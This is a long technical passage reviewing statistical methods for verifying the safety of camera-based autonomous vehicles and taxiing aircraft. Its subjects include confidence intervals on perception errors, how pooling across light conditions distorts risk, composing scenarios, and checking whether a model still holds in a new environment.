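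A new calculation applies the union bound to the taxiing results. The two confusion matrices contain 34 probabilities, so 95% confidence in all of them together requires about 99.85% confidence in each. The chance of exceeding the heading limit within two movements, which was 0.98% with fixed probabilities, then lies between about 0.7% and 1.5%. With 11,108 images, sampling error alone does not change the conclusion that the system is far too dangerous. This range assumes that the images are independent and that the error rates do not vary within a bin.

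To allow for variation within a bin, Cleaveland and colleagues use logistic regression to fit an S-shaped curve to the detections and misses. The curve estimates the probability of detection at each point in the bin, and they widen the interval to cover the estimated variation. Suppose the measured interval for cars 20 to 25 metres from an obstacle is 82% to 86%, and the curve falls from 88% at the near end to 80% at the far end, 4 percentage points either side of its 84% average. The widened interval is then 78% to 90%.

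The team proves that the resulting model is conservative with probability at least 1 − α. If every interval contains all the true detection rates in its bin, the true probabilities of the car's next move lie within those the model allows, so the calculated range must contain the true probability of safety. The union bound limits the chance that any interval misses one of these rates to at most α.

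The proof assumes that the widened intervals cover the true variation within each bin. A logistic curve may not show a sudden drop, such as the one Fremont and colleagues found at the crossing runway. Engineers can test this assumption by collecting many images at closely spaced points within a few bins, but this again requires more data.

### The braking study

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method with the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. They collected about 181,000 data points from 500 runs at 6 metres per second and used them to build models with several bin widths. They then ran 500 test drives at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of them (66%).

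At every bin width, the range calculated from the intervals contained the measured probability of safety. Models that used only the estimated detection rates never matched it. This supports using intervals, but the comparison is partly unequal, since a single number has little chance of matching a measurement exactly, while a range can contain it just by being wide. The results for different bin widths are also not independent, because they were all compared with the same measurement.

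The images from a single run are not independent either. Each run supplied 362 data points on average, or about seven per bin if they were spread evenly over 50 bins. Those seven images would all show the same obstacle in the same light from slightly different distances. At worst, they would contain no more information than one image. Each bin would then have the equivalent of 500 independent images instead of 3,620, and its interval should be about 2.7 times as wide.

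Errors that persist from image to image are a further problem, which wider intervals may not solve. Suppose a tenth of all cars are grey, and the detector always misses grey cars but never misses others. The miss rate per image is 10%. A model that treats images as independent would give a one in ten billion chance of missing the same car ten times in a row, but the true chance is 10%. More images would only confirm the 10% rate per image. Cleaveland and colleagues' measured result fell within their ranges, so persistent errors were too small to make the method fail in that test, but they could be larger with another detector or road.

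*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also relies on the Markov assumption to treat each observed step of a run as an independent trial. The assumption would fail for the grey cars unless the state included the obstacle's colour.

Applying data collected at 6 metres per second to a car travelling at 20 also assumes that the detection rate at a given distance is the same at both speeds. This may be nearly true in a simulator. On a real road, a car that brakes hard from 20 metres per second tips forward and tilts its camera, and slow driving produces few images taken at that tilt. Motion blur also increases with speed, although it affects an obstacle straight ahead less than one at the side of the road. Engineers could check the assumption by collecting a smaller set of images at the higher speed and comparing the detection rates in each bin.

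### Choosing the bin width

Narrow bins contain less variation, but each holds fewer images and receives a smaller share of the allowance for error. Suppose engineers have 10,000 independent images spread evenly over distances from 0 to 50 metres, and the detector's miss rate rises by one percentage point per metre. They want 95% confidence for all bins together. With a miss rate of about 25%, the approximate margins in percentage points are:

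| Bin width | Images per bin | Sampling error | Variation within the bin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 200 | ±10.1 | ±0.5 | ±10.6 |
| 2 m | 400 | ±6.7 | ±1.0 | ±7.7 |
| 5 m | 1,000 | ±3.8 | ±2.5 | ±6.3 |
| 10 m | 2,000 | ±2.5 | ±5.0 | ±7.5 |
| 25 m | 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±12.5 | ±13.9 |

Of these widths, 5 metres gives the smallest total. With ten times as many images, 2 metres would be best, and the margin would be about ±3.1 points. The best width therefore depends on how much data the engineers have and how quickly the error rate changes.

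Wide bins also make the vehicle's movement less precise in the model. Peper and colleagues calculate every bin the vehicle could reach from anywhere in its present one, and leave the choice among them open. Suppose a car travels 2 metres per step and the bins are 5 metres wide. It might stay in its bin or enter the next, depending on where it started. In the worst case, the modelled car enters the next bin at every step, so it approaches the obstacle at 5 metres per step, two and a half times its real speed. The result is still conservative, but it may be too pessimistic to be useful. Their algorithm also tests only the corners of each bin, which is sufficient only if the most extreme movements occur there. That may not be true when the controller is itself a neural network.

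The bins can have different widths. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space by the size of the perception errors and calculates a separate error bound for each region. For the taxiing aircraft, the bands could be narrow near the edges, where errors are most frequent and most dangerous, and wide in the centre.

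### How many images are enough

The rule of dividing 3 by the number of images can also be used to find how many images a target error rate requires. To show at 95% confidence that an error rate is at most 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 independent images with no errors. One error raises the requirement to about 4,700 images, and five errors raise it to about 10,500.

The taxiing model has 15 combinations of position and heading. If the error rate in each may differ under ten conditions of light and weather, there are 150 rates to bound:

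15 × 10 × 3,000 = 450,000 images

This is about 40 times the size of Boeing's test set, and it provides 95% confidence for each rate separately. For 95% confidence in all 150 rates at once, the union bound raises the number per rate to about 8,000 and the total to 1.2 million.

The closed-loop model can nevertheless reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the toy network misreads at most 0.1% of images in each zone and the controller recovers after each error. An accident then requires two misreadings in a row, and its probability over 30 images is at most about 0.003%. Showing that both error rates are this low, at 95% confidence overall, takes about 7,400 error-free images. Showing the same accident probability by driving would take about 100,000 runs without an accident. This reduction is lost if errors persist from one image to the next.

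Engineers can use their images more efficiently by collecting the most where an error is most dangerous. The Boeing data are distributed the opposite way, with only 398 images from the far-left band. None of those aircraft was placed right of the line, but with so few images, the true rate of that error could still be as high as 0.75%.

### Tighter and cheaper intervals

Better statistics can reduce the amount of data needed. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared methods for estimating transition probabilities. Many earlier studies used Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin does not depend on the observed rate:

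margin = √(ln(2/*a*) ÷ 2*n*)

With *a* at 5%, Hoeffding's upper bound for the TaxiNet error that never occurred in 2,101 images is 3.0%, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.18%. The latter is slightly above the earlier 0.14% because it uses half of the allowance for the lower bound. The two methods differ less when the rate is close to 50%, where a corrected version of the Wilson interval, another common method, is slightly better than Clopper-Pearson. The usual Wilson interval is unsuitable for a strict guarantee because its coverage can fall below the stated confidence.

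Meggendorfer and colleagues gained more by using the structure of the model. If a transition has only two possible outcomes, estimating one probability also gives the other. Some probabilities do not affect the property, so engineers need not estimate them. On nine standard test problems, these improvements together reduced the number of samples needed for the same precision by a factor of 2 to 134. None of the problems involved a camera, so the saving for a vehicle could be quite different.

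For the taxiing model, engineers could similarly count how often the network's estimates lead to each of the controller's three commands in each of the 15 states. They would need only 45 probabilities, instead of the 225 entries in a table for position and heading together. But the counts would apply to only one controller, so the engineers would have to recount whenever its rules changed.

Engineers often collect some data, compute a confidence interval, and collect more data if the interval is too wide. Kueffner and colleagues point out that this invalidates ordinary confidence intervals, which assume a sample size chosen in advance. Stopping when the result looks good makes a misleading interval more likely. Several earlier methods for learning models from samples have this flaw.

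Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which remain valid at every point as the data arrive, so the engineers can stop sampling once the range is narrow enough. On average, Kueffner's program needed 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method. It chooses which actions to try and restarts the system as needed, which is easier in a simulator than on a taxiway. It also assumes that each sample comes from the same distribution, so it does not solve the problem of related video frames.

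*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) applies Clopper-Pearson intervals to the TaxiNet confusion data, so even errors that never occurred in the data have an upper bound above zero on their rate. A shield uses these intervals during operation and tracks where the aircraft could be, given its past commands and the network's estimates. The shield allows a command only if that command is safe enough for every set of error rates within the intervals.

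They compared this shield with one that uses the estimated rates as if they were exact. Each was set to minimise failures over 200 simulated runs of 20 steps:

| Shield | Error rates in the test | Failed | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Sampled from the intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Fixed estimates | Sampled from the intervals | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Intervals | Chosen to cause failures | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
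| Fixed estimates | Chosen to cause failures | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |

The intervals reduced failures by about 10 percentage points in both tests, but the aircraft got stuck more often because no command was safe enough. Under the harsher error rates, fewer runs finished safely with intervals than with fixed estimates. The proven guarantee is weaker than these results. At the strictest setting in the experiments, each command is safe with probability at least 95%, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The calculation worked for the 16-state TaxiNet model and another with 50 states, but it was too slow for models with 82 and 344 states.

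## Light and weather that change during operation

Pooling means counting images from all conditions in one confusion matrix. Darkness or fog lasts for many images in a row, so the errors it causes come in clusters. A pooled matrix does not show this clustering, which can make the calculated risk too high or too low.

### Why pooling misleads

Imagine that half of all trips take place in the dark and half in daylight, and that the light never changes during a trip. On one vehicle, a single misread image causes an accident. Its network misreads 20% of images in the dark and none in daylight, so a pooled table gives an error rate of 10%. The risk over ten images is:

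- pooled: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%
- by condition: ½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%

Pooling overstates the risk because it spreads the errors evenly over all trips. The errors actually all occur on dark trips, and many of those trips have several errors even though one is enough for an accident.

On another vehicle, an accident takes three misread images in a row. The network misreads 50% of images in the dark and none in daylight, which makes 25% in a pooled table. The risk over the first three images is:

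- pooled: 0.25³ ≈ 1.6%
- by condition: ½ × 0.5³ ≈ 6.3%

Now pooling understates the risk by a factor of four, because it breaks up the runs of errors that cause accidents. After about 58 images, it overstates the risk instead. The pooled risk keeps growing towards 100%, while the true risk can never exceed 50% because the daylight trips are safe. Engineers therefore cannot correct for pooling with a fixed safety margin.

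### Separate tables for bright and dark

Watson and colleagues build a separate perception abstraction for each environment condition, using only the test images from that condition. For TaxiNet, they sorted Boeing's test images into a bright set and a dark set. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. Its accuracy on the whole test set was 70%, so about 43% of the images must have been bright.

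Each table has a row for every combination of position and heading, so the model no longer has to treat the two errors as independent. These are some of the counts for an aircraft in the centre band, leaving out images for which the network gave a different band:

| True heading | Light | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | bright | 44 | 964 | 30 |
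| Straight | dark | 621 | 499 | 14 |
| Right | bright | 1 | 3 | 258 |
| Right | dark | 23 | 188 | 84 |

In the dark images, the network classified a straight aircraft as pointing left more often than as straight. It made the most dangerous heading error, mistaking a right-pointing aircraft for a left-pointing one, once in the bright images and 23 times in the dark ones.

Some other errors in the dark do not change the steering command. When the aircraft was in the near-left band and pointing straight, the network gave the correct estimate 125 times and placed the aircraft in the centre, pointing left, 765 times. The controller that Păsăreanu and colleagues used commands a right turn for both estimates. Separate tables for position and heading cannot show that the position and heading errors tend to occur together and cancel.

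### Combining scenarios

A scenario is an environment condition with a duration, such as 20 turns of the loop in the dark. Its summary consists of a matrix *A* and a vector *b*:

- *A*(*s*, *s′*) is the probability that an aircraft starting in state *s* ends the scenario in state *s′* without having failed
- *b*(*s*) is the probability that an aircraft starting in *s* fails during the scenario

*A* and *b* both come from the Markov chain for that condition. If *P_e* is the matrix of its transition probabilities and *H* is the number of steps, *P_e*^*H* contains *A* in the entries between safe states and *b* in the column for failure. If *x* is the list of probabilities of the starting states, the risk is *x* · *b*, and *xA* gives the probability that the aircraft survives and ends in each state.

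Two scenarios in a row have the summary:

*A* = *A*₁*A*₂ and *b* = *b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂

The term *b*₁ is the risk of failing in the first scenario. The term *A*₁*b*₂ is the risk of surviving the first scenario and then failing in the second, which starts from the state in which the first ended.

The toy taxiway makes this concrete. The network misreads 5% of bright images and 20% of dark ones, the controller recovers after a correct reading, and each scenario lasts for one image:

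| Scenario | Start | Ends in the centre | Ends at the edge | Reaches the grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | centre | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Bright | edge | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Dark | centre | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Dark | edge | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

An aircraft that starts at the centre has a 0.01 risk of ending up on the grass over one bright and one dark image, in either order. If it starts at the edge, the risk is 0.05 when the bright image comes first and 0.20 when the dark one does. The order matters from the edge because the aircraft is in danger only at the first image. By the second, it has either returned to the centre or is already on the grass.

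Engineers compute each summary once, and combining it with others then takes almost no computation. Computing all the summaries for the taxiing study took about 80 seconds on a laptop, while a direct PRISM calculation for a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios took 482 seconds.

### What the bright and dark tables show

Watson and colleagues calculated the probability that the aircraft exceeds either safety limit during two scenarios of 20 steps each. They did not fix the starting state. Instead, they required the aircraft to start near the centre line with probability at least 90%, and let an optimisation program choose the worst starting distribution that meets this requirement. The two columns of results use a strict and a loose definition of "near":

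| Sequence | Centred and straight | Centre or near bands, any heading |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Pooled, pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 |

With the strict start, the pooled risk is ten times the risk in bright light and little more than half the risk in the dark. If 43% of trips are bright throughout and the rest are dark throughout, the average risk over all trips is about 0.33, which is close to the pooled risk. But at an airport where only a tenth of trips are dark, the average would be about 0.08, and the pooled table would overstate the risk almost fourfold.

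Most of the 0.030 comes from the starts that the requirement leaves open. An aircraft that is certain to start centred and straight has a risk of only 0.009, and the worst start has a risk of 0.221:

0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221 = 0.030

Poor starts also explain most of the effect of scenario order. In the dark, an aircraft with the worst start fails within one scenario with probability 0.829. If the first scenario is bright, the aircraft usually has time to return to the centre line before it gets dark.

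The pooled failure probability after 40 movements is 31%, which is also well below the roughly 58% calculated earlier from separate tables for position and heading, even though the new calculation allows worse starts. The most likely reason is that the joint tables record which errors cancel.

The method can also identify which starting states keep the risk below an acceptable limit. Seven of the 15 starting states keep it below 5% over two bright scenarios. None does so over even one dark scenario, where the lowest risk is 26.5%. With a 5% limit, an operator could therefore let the camera system take control from a range of positions in good light, but from none in the dark.

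Watson and colleagues also modelled conditions that describe the car's surroundings rather than the light. Their miniature race car senses the track walls with lidar, and its three conditions are left turns, right turns and straights. From a nearly ideal start, the risk was 0.069 over four right turns and 0.338 over four left turns. It rose to 0.514 over a right turn, two straights and a left turn, even though this route has only one left turn. The earlier segments apparently leave the car badly positioned for the left turn, and testing each kind of segment separately could miss this.

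### A bound for any order of conditions

An operator rarely knows in advance when it will get dark. Watson and colleagues therefore derive a limit on the risk that holds for every order of the listed scenarios. It requires a condition φ on the starting distribution and a number ε that satisfy two premises for every scenario in the list:

- from any start that satisfies φ, the risk during the scenario is at most ε
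- the aircraft that survive the scenario satisfy φ again at the end

The risk over *k* scenarios, in any order, is then at most:

1 − (1 − ε)^*k*

The proof repeats the same step for each scenario. At least a fraction 1 − ε of the aircraft survive the first scenario. These survivors satisfy φ, so at least a fraction 1 − ε of them survive the next.

On the toy taxiway, let φ be "the aircraft is at the edge with probability at most 20%". The risk is then at most 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 for a dark image and 0.01 for a bright one. After either image, at most 20% of the surviving aircraft are at the edge, so both premises hold with ε = 0.04. For any sequence of 30 bright and dark images, the total risk is at most 1 − 0.96³⁰, or 71%. The true worst case, with every image dark, is 65%. Without φ, one would have to assume that the aircraft might be at the edge before every image, and the limit would be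 99.9%.

Watson and colleagues' two-state example contains a small error that does not affect the rule itself. The risk is 0.2*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, where neither starting probability may exceed 0.7, and they give 0.15 as the limit ε. But the allowed start with *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.3 has a risk of 0.17, so ε must be at least 0.17.

For TaxiNet, they looked for φ by trial. They chose a value of ε, defined φ as all starts whose risk is at most ε in both light conditions, and used Z3, a program that checks logical and numerical constraints, to test whether the survivors still satisfied φ. If the check failed, they raised ε. It succeeded at 0.306:

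| Number of scenarios | Limit on the risk, any mix of bright and dark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 84% |

If every scenario is bright, a stricter φ allows ε = 0.01, and the limit on risk after five scenarios is 5%. The general rule gives a limit of 84% even if the route has only one dark stretch, because it treats every scenario as being as risky as the worst one. Its limit is much closer to the actual risk when the whole route is dark. For an aircraft certain to start centred and straight, the published results imply a risk of between 50% and 52% over two dark scenarios, and the rule's limit is 51.8%.

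The figure of 0.551 for two dark scenarios does not contradict this limit, because it allows a 10% probability that the aircraft starts in the worst possible state, which violates the φ used for the rule.

Engineers who know that darkness is rare can get a better result from the same proof by giving each condition its own ε. If at most 5 of the 30 images on the toy taxiway are dark, the limit falls from 71% to 37%:

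1 − 0.96⁵ × 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.37

### Combining simulation runs

The summaries require a model with few states and a table of errors for each state. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) instead combines recorded simulation runs. It simulates a car separately on a straight, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve, 1,000 times each, and uses these runs to estimate results for seven longer routes.

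After a straight segment, the car may enter an intersection at a different speed or angle than in the separate runs. The method corrects for this by giving more weight to runs that begin in situations the previous segment often produces. This works only if the separate runs include such situations. The largest discrepancy, 0.116, came from a route whose last three segments were in random order. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute it to a poor match between the end of one segment and the start of the next.

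Most discrepancies were smaller, but the method tended to overstate how often the car met two of the requirements. One forbids nearly stopping more than once, and the other forbids driving very slowly for more than three steps in a row. For these requirements, on routes with a fixed order, the combined estimate was higher than the whole-route simulation result in nine of ten cases, by up to 0.078. An analyst would need to add a margin before using such estimates to support a safety claim.

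With 15 minutes of computing for each route, combining runs gave slightly more stable estimates than simulating whole routes. The advantage disappeared when the four kinds of segment had to share the same 15 minutes. Combining runs saves computing time by reusing each set for many routes, so the saving grows with the number of routes engineers want to check.

### What a list of conditions leaves out

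The bound for TaxiNet allows the light to change only every 20 steps, so it does not cover a cloud that darkens five images. Allowing more frequent changes would cover this case, but it would also permit more harmful sequences, so the calculated risk may rise.

Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes in light, such as dusk, to future work. If the error rates at dusk lie between those in the bright and dark tables, a model that can switch tables at every image covers them, because an error rate halfway between two others has the same effect as choosing between them with a coin toss. But intermediate light can be worse than either extreme. In simulations by Fremont and colleagues, the early taxiing system did well at noon and poorly soon afterwards, when the aircraft's shadow appeared in the camera image.

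Each condition's table still pools different kinds of images. The dark table combines all the dark images, whatever made them dark, and the model makes a new draw from this mixture at every step. If a dirty lens causes most of the errors in the dark, those errors will cluster on the aircraft with dirty lenses, and the dark table will misstate the risk just as the pooled one did. Splitting the conditions further reduces this problem but requires more data.

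The rule also gives no limit for a condition that nobody listed, such as snow on the taxiway.

Finally, calculating an overall accident rate from the bright and dark results requires the share of trips in each condition. If every trip is either bright or dark throughout, the strict-start results give an average risk of 0.030 plus 0.521 times the share of dark trips. This average is below 5% only if fewer than 4% of trips are dark. An airport's flight schedule and weather records could provide the share, but it would differ between airports and seasons.

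### Weather as a random process

If records show how often conditions change, the model can include the condition in its state and let it change at random. The two vehicles from the pooling example show why the rate of change matters. In every row of this table, half of all images are dark and the pooled error rates are the same:

| Chance that the light switches between images | One error causes an accident, ten images | Three errors in a row cause an accident, three images |
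|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 55% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 65% | 1.6% |

If the light has a 50% chance of switching from one image to the next, the results match the pooled results, because the light in each image is then independent of the light in the previous one. Estimating the true chance requires recordings of continuous operation, because shuffled test images don't show how often the light changes.

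*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the surroundings of a warehouse vehicle. It defines 16 situations using four yes-or-no questions: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is nearby. In the paper's example, an empty area stays empty at the next step with probability 0.85, a person appears with probability 0.03, and the vehicle fails with probability 0.01. When a person is present, the probability of failure rises to 0.07.

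Proma and colleagues' model does not track the vehicle's position, so it cannot show how several small errors add up to a collision. It also leaves out situations that never occurred in testing, which they acknowledge may include rare but dangerous ones.

A fixed chance of switching also implies that fog that has lasted an hour is just as likely to clear in the next minute as fog that has just formed. A model can avoid this by including in its state how long the fog has lasted, but this requires more states.

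The consequences of a perception failure can also depend on when it happens. In the model from *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), failures led only to serious accidents in some braking states and only to minor ones in others.

### Weather as an adversary's choice

Analysts who lack reliable weather statistics can assume worst-case weather instead. They then have to decide whether an imagined adversary picks the weather once for the whole trip or can change it along the way.

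Two conditions that cannot cause an accident when constant can cause one when they alternate. Suppose that in fog, the network on the toy taxiway misreads 20% of images in the centre and none at the edge, and that in glare it does the opposite. In constant fog, the aircraft sometimes reaches the edge but always returns. In constant glare, an aircraft that starts in the centre never leaves it. If fog and glare alternate from image to image, the aircraft reaches the grass within 30 images with probability 46%. If the adversary knows where the aircraft is and chooses the more harmful condition for each image, the probability is 64%.

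*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) studies the case where the environment is chosen once and stays fixed. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the controller receives only imperfect observations of the state. An adversary selects one of several environments, each with its own observation probabilities, and the goal is to find the controller that does best in its worst environment. This model suits weather that outlasts the trip, but it would miss the danger in the fog and glare example.

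*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* lets the light change at every step and uses a continuous range of conditions instead of a list. In its test of automatic braking, a small network generates the camera image from the car's distance, its speed and the height of the sun, which can be anywhere from the horizon to directly overhead. A successful proof covers every sequence of sun heights in that range, including dusk and impossible sequences in which the sun jumps from the horizon to its highest point within a twentieth of a second.

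The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They proved that the car stops in time from 4,677 of them, found a crash in 3,498, and left 1,825 unresolved. Most of the crashes have little to do with light, because even with perfect perception, the car could not stop in time from about 3,150 of the cells at the model's maximum braking of 7.9 metres per second squared. These results give no probability of an accident, and they hold for the generated images, which may differ from real camera images.

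## Checking whether the model holds in a new environment

A model built from images of one airport can be correct and still give the wrong risk at another. On the toy taxiway, the earlier 95% intervals put the error rate between 7.2% and 13.4%, and the risk of reaching the grass within 30 images between 13% and 38%. If the aircraft moves to an airport with paler tarmac, where the network misreads 20% of images, the risk is 64%. The original calculation doesn't cover this case because the new error rate lies outside the interval it used.

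The same thing can happen at a single airport when winter comes. More images from the old conditions would not help, because they would only narrow the intervals. Peper and colleagues therefore collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the old model still applies.

### Comparing new errors with old intervals

Their method has five steps:

1. In the old environment *E*, record runs with true states and build an interval Markov decision process from them.
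2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of safe behaviour that the intervals allow, written 1 − β.
3. In the new environment *E′*, record more runs with true states.
4. For each state, turn the new counts into a belief about the probability of each estimate.
5. Calculate how much of that belief lies inside the old intervals.

The belief in step 4 is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one parameter for each possible estimate. All parameters start at 1, which makes every list equally plausible, and each new image adds 1 to the parameter for the estimate it produced.

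In an example from the paper, the error in a simulated car's estimated position falls into one of 11 bins. In one state, the errors from 28 images fall into four neighbouring bins, with counts of 3, 7, 11 and 7, and the other seven bins are empty. Adding 1 to each count gives the parameters 4, 8, 12, 8 and seven 1s, which total 39. The expected probability of the most common error is therefore 12 ÷ 39, or 31%. The seven empty bins still have a combined expected probability of 7 ÷ 39, or 18%, because the starting belief has a strong influence when there are so few images.

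If **n** is the list of new counts for state *s*, the conformance score of that state is:

1 − γ_*s* = share of Dirichlet(1 + **n**) that lies inside the old intervals for *s*

A program estimates this share by drawing many random lists from the belief and counting those that satisfy every interval.

The toy taxiway is simple enough for an exact calculation, because each image is either read correctly or misread. In the centre, the old interval for the misreading rate *r* runs from 7.2% to 13.4%. Before any new images arrive, 6.2% of the belief lies inside it. If the network then misreads 2 of 20 new images, the belief becomes proportional to *r*² × (1 − *r*)¹⁸, and 36% of it lies inside the interval. Other counts give:

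| New images | Misread | Observed rate | Conformance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 86% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 13% |
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | below 0.001% |

The top row matches the old error rate exactly but scores only 36%, because 20 images leave the true rate very uncertain. A low score can therefore result from a real shift or from too little data. The bottom row scores almost zero because the network has improved. The score measures whether the new errors resemble the old ones, so a safer environment can also score low.

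### The nested guarantee

For the old environment, the guarantee has one probability inside another:

Pr over data [ Pr over runs (safe in *E*) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability describes how often the vehicle behaves safely. The outer one describes how often the procedure would produce intervals that contain the true error probabilities. For the new environment, the corresponding statement is:

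Pr over belief [ Pr over runs (safe in *E′*) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

With confidence 1 − γ, the old model also covers the new environment, and if it does, a run there is safe with probability at least 1 − β. This holds because, if the new error probabilities lie inside the old intervals, the model checker has already included them in its search for the worst case. The guarantee doesn't depend on the confidence level α, because it no longer matters whether the intervals were right about the old environment. The printed theorem mistakenly names the old system where the proof uses the new one, and mistakenly describes the outer probability as one over data, although γ comes from a belief.

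The two numbers describe different kinds of failure. Suppose 1 − γ is 0.8 and 1 − β is 0.99. If the model applies, at most 1% of runs fail. But there may be a 20% chance that it does not apply at that airport, in which case the calculation does not limit the failure rate there. Multiplying the numbers gives a valid lower bound of 0.79 on the probability that a single run succeeds, but the product doesn't show that many runs could fail for the same reason.

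Peper and colleagues compute a graded belief that the old model holds in the new environment, because an ordinary significance test would only accept or reject the model. The belief means little without the safety bound, because widening the model's intervals raises the belief but lowers the bound. Intervals from 0 to 1, for example, fit every environment perfectly but give no safety guarantee.

### The waypoint task

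The main experiment is a simulation without a camera. An agent starts in one corner of a 12 by 12 square and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting barriers along two sides. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the waypoint's position, which become more accurate as it approaches. The team divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The guaranteed probability of success under the model was 0.69 from the corner and 0.84 from a point closer to the waypoint.

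To create a shift, the team added a constant offset to the estimates. They recorded 1,000 runs in each of 14 environments:

| Environments | Offset | Runs that succeeded | Conformance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 10 | 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly, but the groups were easy to separate. With an offset of 2.45, the agent aims at a point outside the circle it has to reach. The team counted an environment as shifted only if its measured success rate was clearly below the model's range, which began at 0.58. They left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not label them conclusively. A shift that cuts success from 100% to 80% would matter greatly to an operator, but the experiment does not show how the score would change in that case.

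The safety bound also depends heavily on the size of the tiles:

| Tile width | Guaranteed probability of success | Conformance score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

The agent and its surroundings are the same in every row. With the largest tiles, the model's worst case is almost certain failure, which reflects the tile size more than the agent. The figure for the smallest tiles is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 0.69 and 0.58 for tiles of the same width. The settings may have differed, but the paper does not report this.

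### The mountain car

The other experiment uses images from the mountain car task, a standard benchmark in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill and must rock back and forth to gain momentum. A network estimates the car's position from an image of the scene, while the controller receives the exact speed. The team added random noise to the pixels and collected 100 images in each of about 1,000 tiles. In one example, on a track 1.8 units long, the position error was 0.01 without noise and 0.25 at the noise level used for the model.

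For two reported starting states, the model gave a guaranteed probability of 0.9991 that the car reaches the top within 200 steps. In both, the car is already high on the slope and moving towards the top at or near its maximum speed. Under the benchmark's standard equations of motion, it gets there in three or four steps even if the controller pushes the wrong way every time, so these two results barely test the network. Starting at the bottom of the valley would be a much harder test, because the car would depend on many good estimates in a row.

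The team then scored the model on 50 new runs with the same level of noise, and reported no score for any other level. So neither experiment tested whether the method detects a shift in images. Pixel noise is also a mild substitute for weather, because it changes independently from one image to the next.

### From one state to the whole model

Peper and colleagues combine the states' scores by taking their median. They considered the minimum but found it too sensitive to states with little data. The median is 0.78 or more whenever over half of the states score at least 0.78, however low the rest score. For the taxiing aircraft, the median over 15 states could stay high even if the network failed in all six states of the two far bands, where errors are most dangerous.

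The theorem requires the new probabilities to lie inside the intervals in every state at once. The team presents the minimum as the conservative choice, but even that is too generous. Their method updates each state's belief separately, so the probability that all states fit is the product of the scores. If both zones of the toy taxiway score 86%, the figure for the whole model is about 74%. With 576 tiles that each score 99%, it is:

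0.99⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

For 95% confidence in the whole model, each tile would need a score of about 0.99991. The reported medians are 0.65 to 0.78, so they can serve as a warning signal, but they are not the confidence 1 − γ in the theorem. Engineers could reduce the problem by leaving out states that the vehicle cannot reach or that hardly affect the risk. For future work, the team similarly proposes concentrating the check on the states with the most probability in the safety calculation.

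The new data must also include the true state for every image. Engineers with enough labelled images for a high score could often build a new interval model from those images alone. The new model would be useful even if the errors have changed, whereas a low score only shows that the old model may not apply.

### Counting failures directly

Engineers who can record complete runs in the new environment can use the simpler method of counting failures. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) certifies a controller this way, using *N* runs that start from the deployment distribution. If *k* runs fail, the probability of safe behaviour follows a Beta distribution with parameters *N* − *k* and *k* + 1.

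In the unshifted waypoint environments, all 1,000 runs succeeded. With *N* = 1,000 and *k* = 0, this distribution puts 99% of its weight above 0.995, a much stronger result than the interval model's 0.69. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bounds computed directly from observed runs were also consistently tighter than those from an interval-model method with the same number of runs. Interval models must divide the allowance for error among many transitions, so their bounds weaken as the model grows.

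But counting requires the camera system to steer, and a thousand trial runs with an untested system could cause many accidents. An interval model needs only images with known true states, which engineers can record while a pilot steers. It also covers starting states and controllers that nobody has tried in the new environment.

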